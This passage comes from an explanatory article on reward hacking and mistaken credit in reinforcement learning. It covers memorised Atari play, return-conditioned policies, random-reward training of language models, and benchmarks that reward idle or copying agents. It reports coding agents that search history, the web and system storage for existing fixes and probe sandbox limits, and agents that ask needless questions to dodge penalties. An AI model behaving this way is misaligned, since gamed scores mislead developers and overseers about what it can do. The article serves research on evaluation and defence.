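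They demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores everything it has tried in a tree, repeats the best sequence of actions found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. Because the same actions always produce the same result, it needs to try each sequence only once to know how much reward that sequence earns. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, the Brute beat the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

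Machado and colleagues' remedy, called sticky actions, makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses a at step t, the game executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25, so a new action takes effect immediately three times in four, and exactly one step late with probability 0.25 · 0.75 ≈ 0.19. A memorised sequence that changes action 10 times has a 5.6 per cent chance of running exactly as planned, and one with 50 changes has less than a one-in-a-million chance. A closed-loop policy can detect a late move and adjust.

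The table shows average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) is an older method, used here with hand-designed image features.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), no randomness | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
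| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute had the highest score in two of the five games. Sticky actions reduced its score by at least 62 per cent in every game, while DQN's fell by at most 11 per cent. Sarsa(λ), which does not rely on memorised sequences, lost up to 19 per cent, so sticky actions also made some games a little harder for it.

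The agents in this comparison also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute's low scores show that it could no longer learn a good sequence, because it seldom encountered the same history twice. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015) that show more directly what happens to a policy that has already memorised a game. An evolved agent that relied on memorisation did much worse after Hausknecht and Stone added mild randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in games without it but did better in games with it.

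The type of randomness matters. Some researchers had started each test with a random number of idle steps, but the game was predictable after that, and methods like the Brute still did well. Others occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one, which can send the player over the edge in Q*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid. With sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous move, the player can stop before reaching the edge, and the old move will probably not continue long enough to cause a fall. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) later used sticky actions with the same probability of 0.25 in all its experiments.

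The Brute's sequence of actions produced its score, so the credit was not a mistake. The sequence would be a good solution for someone who only wanted a high score in one unchanging game. But the benchmark was meant to measure whether an agent could learn to make decisions in many situations. By that standard the Brute is a case of reward hacking, although its designers built it to expose the weakness.

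### Copying the episodes that paid

A memorised sequence of actions earns the same score as long as the game stays the same. Other training methods teach the agent to copy lucky episodes even when the luck won't repeat.

These methods use a fixed collection of past episodes to train a model to predict which action an agent took, given the state and the return the episode went on to earn. To use the model, someone specifies a high return, and the model picks the actions that usually came before such a return. The best-known example is Decision Transformer, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

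Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.1 · 10 − 0.9 · 10 = −8 on average. Declining it pays +1. A collection of 1,000 episodes, half of them with the bet, would typically look like this:

| Action | Episodes | Returned +10 | Returned +1 | Returned −10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | −8 |
| Decline | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | +1 |

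The model learns the probability of an action given the return R, which by Bayes' rule is

p(a | s, R) = p(R | s, a) · p(a | s) / p(R | s)

For R = +10, this gives betting a probability of 1, because the agent bet in every episode that returned +10. Conditioning the model on +10 therefore produces a policy that always bets and loses 8 points on average. More data would not help, because losing bets, including the 450 here, never return +10. An algorithm that estimates the average return of each action would include those losses and learn not to bet.

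This is mistaken credit, not reward hacking. The policy fails the intended goal and also earns a low proxy reward, so it has not exploited the reward function. The training method is at fault because it treats a win as evidence that betting was the right choice.

Asking for a modest return does not always avoid the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with two bets and a safe action that always pays 1. In the data, agents chose the three actions equally often. One bet paid 1 about half the time but lost 2.5 on average, so about a third of the episodes that returned exactly 1 came from this bet and the rest from the safe action. A policy that copies those episodes when asked for a return of 1 averages −2.5/3 + 2/3 ≈ −0.17.

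Paster and colleagues proved that a policy trained in this way can reliably reach a target only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the invented bet, a target of +10 fails this condition because the chance of winning is 0.1 over all the episodes that took the bet but 1 over those that returned +10.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts episodes into groups. Training encourages it to form groups that help predict the agent's actions, but penalises it if the groups also help another network predict what the environment will do next. Episodes can therefore be grouped by whether the agent bet, but not by whether it won. ESPER then trains the policy on each group's average return. In the invented example, the two groups average −8 and +1, so the policy declines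 the bet when given the highest available average as its target.

The researchers compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates the value of actions from recorded data. Each figure is a method's best average performance, on a scale where 1 is the highest expected performance any policy could achieve.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
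| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The results come from three training runs per method, on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed. They needed new tasks because most of the usual tests, including the Atari games, involve so little chance that repeating a successful sequence of actions works. Predictable benchmarks had hidden this weakness and had also let agents score well by memorising.

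Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a similar example, in which one action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a reward of 100 and another always earns 10. A policy asked for 100 takes the gamble, which is worth only 1 on average. In their method, a network summarises the rest of each episode in a variable z, and the policy learns to predict the agent's actions from z and what has happened so far. The summary must satisfy two conditions at every step:

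MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once the history, state and action are known, z must provide no further information about the reward or the next state. It may record that the agent later bet, but not whether the bet won. In Jarrett and colleagues' curiosity method, by contrast, z represented only the random part of the outcome.

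To use the trained policy, the system samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each and chooses the value with the highest estimate. It therefore averages over luck instead of assuming that the luck will be good. Limiting only how much information z can hold would not be enough, because a tight limit removes information about the agent's own actions and a loose one allows z to include information about luck.

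Yang and colleagues have two main objections to ESPER. First, it checks whether its groups reveal the next state but not whether they reveal a random reward. If the result of the bet appeared only in the reward, ESPER could still put the winners in their own group. Second, it describes each group only by its average return, so the policy may mix two very different plans that earn the same amount on average. Yang and colleagues report that their method performs significantly better than Decision Transformer when rewards and transitions are highly random.

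### Why a random reward should teach nothing

In the betting example, the return depends on whether the agent bet, but researchers have also trained language models on rewards that do not depend on the model's behaviour.

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a mathematics question, and a program awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. If a coin toss replaces the program, the reward R is independent of the answer y, and the expected policy gradient is

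E[R · ∇log π(y)] = E[R] · E[∇log π(y)] = E[R] · Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = E[R] · ∇Σ π(y) = E[R] · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because R and y are independent. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change.

Many researchers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage

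A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a coin gives four answers the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Another set of tosses could just as easily reverse them, so each answer has an expected advantage of zero. It makes no difference if most of the answers are correct, because then most of the penalised answers are correct too.

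The reward is also purely exogenous in Dietterich and colleagues' sense. With a fair coin, every policy earns 0.5 per answer on average, so a policy has nothing to exploit.

### Language models that improved anyway

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, on random rewards greatly improved its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model answered 49.4 per cent of them correctly before this training.

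| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | It is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | It matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains something in the box reserved for the final answer | 13.8 |

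Setting the coin's probability to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 changed the speed of improvement, but the gains were still 15 to 20 points. When no answer ever earned a reward, nothing changed, as the formula predicts.

Rewarding incorrect answers may help for reasons that don't apply to random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning. A model's answer must also be in a readable form to match the incorrect one, so the reward favours readable answers too.

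The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version, improved with random rewards only after about 100 training steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards, including the one for incorrect answers. Two versions of OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with rewards based on true answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse.

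### How clipping can favour likely answers

The zero-gradient proof leaves out a feature of GRPO called clipping, which stops one batch of answers from changing the policy too much. For each token, a word or part of a word, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token with a positive advantage has risen above the upper limit, it gets no further push upwards. A token with a negative advantage gets no further push downwards once it is below the lower limit.

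| Ratio ρ | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Up | None | Up |
| Within the limits | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1 + ε | None | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pulls a token's probability back towards its old value from either side. But a token that was already very likely can cross only the lower limit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 · 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping may sometimes push the token's probability up but never down. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross both. With this ε, any token above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 has the same upward bias. Each round of training starts from the probabilities the last one produced,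 so the bias can gradually strengthen what the model was already likely to write.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. In one experiment they switched it off in the code, and in the other two they adjusted the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per set of answers, which keeps ρ at 1. None of these runs matched the improvement of about 21 points with clipping. However, training without clipping was unstable, and some repeat runs with different random seeds reached high scores by chance. Clipping therefore makes the improvement much more reliable.

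Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping bias and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

### Python that nobody runs

If clipping improves the model by strengthening existing habits, some of those habits must already have been useful. Shao and colleagues identified one such habit, "code reasoning". Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 per cent of these answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6 per cent.

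If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to 0.956 · 60.9 + 0.044 · 28.0 ≈ 59.5 per cent, a gain of about 10 points. The observed gain was 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one style. The calculation is rough, because questions that the model first answered in words may differ in difficulty from the rest.

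Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same change lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The format reward stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they withheld it from answers containing Python. Under the same restriction, the reward for incorrect answers still raised the model's MATH-500 score, perhaps because it encouraged other useful habits, such as less repetition.

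### Questions the model may have seen before

Wu and colleagues think that the training mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. Qwen's developers trained it on text from the internet, where copies of public test questions and their solutions are common. To test for memorisation, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2 per cent correctly.

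They then generated new arithmetic problems at random, with up to 20 steps of calculation, and trained the same model on those with 5 or 10 steps. The answers were often long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the reward for true answers gave partial credit for coming close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + δ), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

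This is strong evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the Python habit may be less useful for them. Shao and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remains accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it could not do by reciting an old answer.

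Results on the AIME, a demanding American school competition, fit the memory explanation better. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which were too recent to be in its training data, all the rewards except the one based on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

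The two explanations are compatible, because the same model could assign high probability both to the tokens of a way of working through problems and to those of particular remembered answers. Wu and colleagues' explanation also relies on clipping, and they disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about which of the two clipping strengthens.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training data that is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over different tokens. A policy with low entropy gives its most probable answers more consistently, but those answers may still be poor. However, the dispute is largely about whether the model had already seen the test questions, and clean training data does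 not rule that out.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) names particular layers that, in its account, switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model could also start getting a question right by writing code or putting its answer in the required box.

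Some of the improvement may not require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the official chat format, and that training on random rewards largely brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

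The policy is not reward hacking here, because its average reward is the same before and after training. Individual updates do give credit by mistake, and clipping prevents those mistakes from cancelling completely. A researcher who attributes the higher test score to the reward makes a more consequential error, because the reward contained no information.

### Testing with fresh randomness

One way to check all these policies is to repeat the test with new random events. If someone replayed the actions from the 50 winning bets, the average return would fall from +10 to about −8. A single replay could mislead, because one bet in ten would win again. Only one in a thousand would win all of three replays.

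The new randomness has to affect whatever the policy may be relying on. Random idle steps at the start of an Atari game left the rest of the game predictable. Tossing new coins for the language model's answers would reveal nothing, because its average reward would still be 0.5, so Wu and colleagues had to generate new questions instead. Fresh randomness also does not expose an exploit that earns reward reliably. For example, the greenhouse robot under the leak would still average 5 points a day in next year's weather.

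Random rewards can serve as a control, and a summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference recommends including them whenever researchers test a new training method. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4, so rewarding correctness added only 7.7 points. This difference may understate what the model learned from the rewards for correct answers. With those rewards, its use of Python rose and then fell as it became better at solving problems in words, a change that random rewards did not produce.

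## Language-model agents credited with results they did not produce

Language-model agents are language models connected to tools such as a database, a web browser or a command line, which they use over many steps to complete a task. When an agent stops, a program typically compares the final state of the database, website or code with the state that the task requires. The program does not check how that state came about, so it can reward an agent for something the agent did not do.

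In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and can read and change the company's records. The reward is the product of two checks:

reward = D · F

D is 1 if the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the agent's replies contain every fact the task requires, so it is always 1 when the task requires none.

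*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values the database check because it requires no subjective judgement. But the check does not assess the agent's methods. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adopts the reward of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, records whether the agent complied with the policy but does not count this in the score. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a similar gap in the database tasks of another benchmark, AgentBench. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record's identifier scores as much as one that looked it up.

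### Tasks in which nothing should change

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse. The database should end up unchanged, so an agent that never replies also passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks and found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6 per cent of its retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

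The benchmark's designers had already put the database in the required state, so the idle agent only had to leave it alone. An agent that tries to help can do worse, because it may give in to the customer and issue a refund that the policy forbids.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that replied with the whole database. It passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks that required a short piece of text, such as "4", that appeared somewhere in the data. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, had a related flaw. Some of its questions had no answer, and the language model that judged the replies accepted an empty reply as correct.

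Researchers cannot detect the idle agent by repeating the test. They often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts, or pass^k, the share that it passes in all k attempts. The idle agent scores 38 per cent on both for every k.

Later versions of the benchmark have changed some of the scoring, but the airline tasks still use the database and required-fact checks. The March 2026 release of τ²-bench lets a language model judge statements about the conversation in only 40 of the 114 retail tasks, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) chose τ²-bench partly because it has many tasks in which the agent should refuse. An idle agent could therefore still pass some of them, although the 38 per cent figure applies only to the original benchmark.

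Princeton researchers who run a public leaderboard made a different correction by removing flawed tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and the leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. The problems include wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and flight dates in the past. A refusal task with a correct answer key has none of these problems, so the clean version may still reward an agent for doing nothing.

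### Subtracting the score for doing nothing

The idle agent's score can serve as the no-action baseline. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark of large labelling jobs, reports how much of the gap between a trivial baseline and a perfect score each model closes:

corrected score = (s − b) / (c − b)

Here, s is the model's score, b is the baseline and c is the highest possible score. For the τ-bench airline tasks, b is 38 per cent and c is 100 per cent, so an agent that scores 54 per cent has a corrected score of (54 − 38) / (100 − 38) ≈ 26 per cent. The table applies the formula to results from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) and to the two agents in the audit.

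| Agent | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 10% |
| Idle agent | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o agent from the audit | 35% | −5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning setting | 30% | −13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | −35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | −45% |

The correction keeps the agents in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. Opus 4.1's score is about 1.2 times that of Opus 4 before the correction and 2.7 times afterwards. The correction also affects comparisons between benchmarks. A score of 50 per cent becomes 19 per cent on the airline tasks but 47 per cent on the retail tasks, where the idle agent passes only 6 per cent.

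A negative score means that the agent passed fewer tasks than an idle agent would have. The agent may still be able to do useful work, which may not be apparent from a single score.

| Agent | Passed, of the 19 tasks an idle agent passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses too often | 17 | 5 | 44% | 10% |
| Agrees too often | 7 | 15 | 44% | 10% |

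The second agent completes three times as many of the tasks that need some action, but also makes many changes it should not. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show both facts, which an airline would want to know. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing would also help, since an idle agent would then fail.

### Repairs that already exist

On most coding benchmarks, an agent that does nothing scores zero. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks build tasks from bugs already fixed in public software projects. The benchmark gives the agent the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and later runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

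However, the agent may still be able to find the developers' repair. Version-control software records every change to a project, and going back to an earlier version does not delete the later records. The repair may also be in the project's public repository, in a newer release of the software, or in files left over from setting up the task. An agent that finds the repair can copy it and pass the tests.

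People wrote the repair before the agent started, so it comes from outside the agent, but the agent decides whether to look for it. Subtracting the no-action baseline therefore does not remove the credit for the repair, as with the StarCraft agents that handed control to the built-in AI. The useful test is to remove the outside source and check whether the agent still succeeds.

The same problem can occur without any record of past repairs. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, ran a correct reference program before the agent's program in the same process. The reference program's results could stay in memory, where the agent's program could read them.

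### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents would look for an existing fix even after the researcher had removed it. Gui selected 20 difficult tasks from a private collection, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from five Chinese companies attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

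Gui removed the later history, blocked network access and let the agents read files but not change them. The study therefore measured attempts to find the repair, not successful copying, and it has no scores from before and after cleaning. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels:

- looking for later versions of the code in the project's history or online
- searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted records
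- searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the test environment

Routine reading of the project's history and writing a fix from memory did not count. The next table covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It leaves out the one about a fault in FFmpeg's build configuration, where Gui considers it normal to inspect the installed software.

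| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt in three runs, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Excluding the Claude baseline, the models made an attempt in 35 of the 72 model-task combinations (49 per cent). A combination counts if any of its three runs included an attempt, so the rate for single runs could be much lower. Some entries are also ambiguous. In a few, the only recorded behaviour was listing directories of installed software, which an engineer might do for an ordinary reason.

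Agents usually tried to solve the problem first and searched for an existing repair when they got stuck. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark and that the repair might still be in the files. It searched the history, the network and the rest of the computer, found nothing, and went back to planning its own repair. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their code. When this failed, it worked out a repair by analysing the code it had.

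No model searched for an answer to the two simplest-sounding tasks, correcting an email address and adding a label for an image format. Gui reports that more models tended to search for answers to harder tasks, and measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between runs. This measure works only for tasks that agents sometimes solve, because the reward doesn't vary on tasks they always fail, just as it doesn't on tasks they always solve.

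Gui takes the clean result for Opus 4.8 as evidence that recent Claude models no longer behave this way. However, the same model often behaved this way in a study by the coding-software company Cursor, where agents had access to the internet and the project's history.

### What happens to scores after cleaning

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a Cursor study in which a separate AI agent examined 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The agent classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as having retrieved an existing fix. In 57 per cent of all attempts, Opus found the fix on the public web, and in 9 per cent it searched the project's history.

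In one task from a related benchmark, the agent could not reproduce a bug because the test environment contained a newer version of the program, in which developers had already fixed the bug. This led the agent to look for their fix.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to download approved software packages. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved before and after these changes.

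| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% |

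On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points before the change and by 6.0 points afterwards, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depended on access to the history or the web. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model's score fell the most, which makes the result more credible.

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by only 14.1 points, although about 55 of its original 87.1 points (63 per cent) came from attempts that retrieved the repair. If the model lost only tasks for which it had retrieved the repair, and gained no new ones, it could still solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving it.

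*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed only the later history, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. None of the eight models it tested scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 fell the most, by 8.0 points. In Cursor's tests on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 fell by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the effort setting, even though Cursor also restricted the web. The software around the model and its instructions probably account for some of the difference. Jain reports that agents searched for repairs more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

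Cleaning the environment by blocking the web can remove documentation that an honest programmer would use, so part of any fall in the score may be unrelated to copying. No change to the environment can remove a repair that the model memorised in training. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) counts the use of such memories as an exploit, while Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model. Gui's definition makes sense for judging the agent's conduct, but a remembered repair still inflates a score meant to measure the ability to fix unfamiliar bugs.

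Instructions can help too. *Shortcutting the Fix* tested three models and found that telling them to build original solutions greatly reduced the exploits, with little effect on how well they solved problems. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) found that a similar instruction reduced copying in a model especially prone to it, but did not eliminate it.

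Copying is sometimes acceptable, since a company that wants a bug fixed may be glad to have its developers' existing repair. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) includes tasks in which someone has already fixed the reported bug in the agent's copy of the code. In one version of these tasks, the project's history contains the repair, so reading the history is a sensible way to find out that the code needs no change. As in the refund example, though, the code would also pass the tests if the agent changed nothing and never checked.

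### Tests that pass only sometimes

Programmers call a test flaky if it gives different results on the same code, perhaps because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes preventing flaky results, but the errors they measured came from other flaws. How much an agent could gain from retrying therefore has to be calculated.

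If a test passes on broken code 10 per cent of the time, the formula used for the NetHack agent's redraws gives a 41 per cent chance of at least one pass in five independent runs and a 65 per cent chance in ten.

Whether retrying helps the agent depends on which test run is used to grade it. If a program runs the test once after the agent has finished, the chance of passing stays at 10 per cent however often the agent ran the test itself. If the agent can resubmit its work until it passes, ten submissions give it the 65 per cent chance without fixing the bug. A lucky pass can also mislead an agent that is trying to fix the bug into stopping after a change that had no effect.

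Designers can look for such tests by running each test repeatedly on the broken code. They need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this test pass at least once. They could instead require three passes in a row. But if the test also fails 10 per cent of the time on correct code, this rule would reject 27 per cent of good repairs, so it would be better to fix or remove the test.

### What training on these scores reinforces

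Developers also train agents on tasks of this kind, which can reinforce whatever behaviour earns a high score. A hypothetical airline agent might pass 20 per cent of the 31 tasks that an idle agent fails and 60 per cent of the 19 that an idle agent passes. On average it would pass 6.2 + 11.4 = 17.6 tasks, fewer than the 19 it would pass by doing nothing, so training it on the total could push it towards inaction.

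Once the agent stops acting altogether, it may have trouble recovering. Under GRPO, the algorithm used in the random-reward experiments, attempts that all do nothing get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and they provide no signal for changing the policy. This is mainly a problem for weak agents, because a more capable agent that can tell which requests it should refuse would get more reward by acting on the others.

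In coding tasks, training reinforces searching most when honest attempts fail. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task eight times. In seven attempts it tries to work out the repair and fails, and in the other it finds the developers' repair and passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.6, and each of the others has about −0.4. On an easy task where all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so training does not reinforce searching. This would explain why Gui's agents searched more on harder tasks.

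Flaky tests need not favour any behaviour if each attempt gets one scored run, because every attempt then has the same chance of passing by luck. But if agents can resubmit, an attempt with ten submissions earns 0.65 on average and an attempt with one earns 0.10, so training would favour retrying.

Several developers have seen agents search for existing repairs during training. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training environments no longer contained the repository's later history. Late in training, the model learned to reconnect to the public repository or download the repair by other means. Agents need the network for documentation and software packages, so instead of cutting it off, the developers blocked commands that combined a repository address with a way of downloading from it. After refining this rule, they inspected the agent's work by hand and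 found that the behaviour had effectively disappeared.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied fixes from project histories and code from leftover files during both training and evaluation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes similar behaviour in early experiments. Xiaomi cut off outside network access and cleaned the environments until a separate agent could find no remaining leaks. During training, a grading model also set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed had used a leaked answer. In the example with eight attempts, all the rewards would then be zero, so the search would gain no advantage.

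The share of confirmed cases of using a leak stayed below 2 per cent throughout Xiaomi's final training run. MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched for the answer on three of the nine tasks in Gui's results table, although the environment contained no leak. These figures are compatible because Gui's counts attempts rather than confirmed use. They suggest that removing the reward for successful copying does not fully remove the tendency to search.

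Other evidence comes from evaluation and is less informative about the cause. Adams and colleagues, at the AI company Poolside, saw a model's SWE-Bench Pro score jump by 20 per cent over a weekend of training, to about 64 per cent, with no matching rise on other benchmarks. The benchmark's files still contained the later history, and the agent had learned to use it. This shows that the behaviour grew during training, but not which training tasks had rewarded it. Gui believes that models learn to search for answers when their training environments leak them. The reports from Qwen and Xiaomi make this plausible, although Gui trained no models to test it.

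There is much less evidence that training reinforces inaction. The agent that scored 38 per cent on τ-bench did nothing because the auditors had programmed it that way. The closest example from training comes from Cursor, which trains Composer on its users' reactions. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, models learned to avoid negative rewards by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits and by issuing broken commands. There is even less evidence for retrying against a flaky test. The only support is the arithmetic and the checklist's warning, with no observed case from training or evaluation.

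## Advertising and recommendation systems credited with purchases that would have happened anyway

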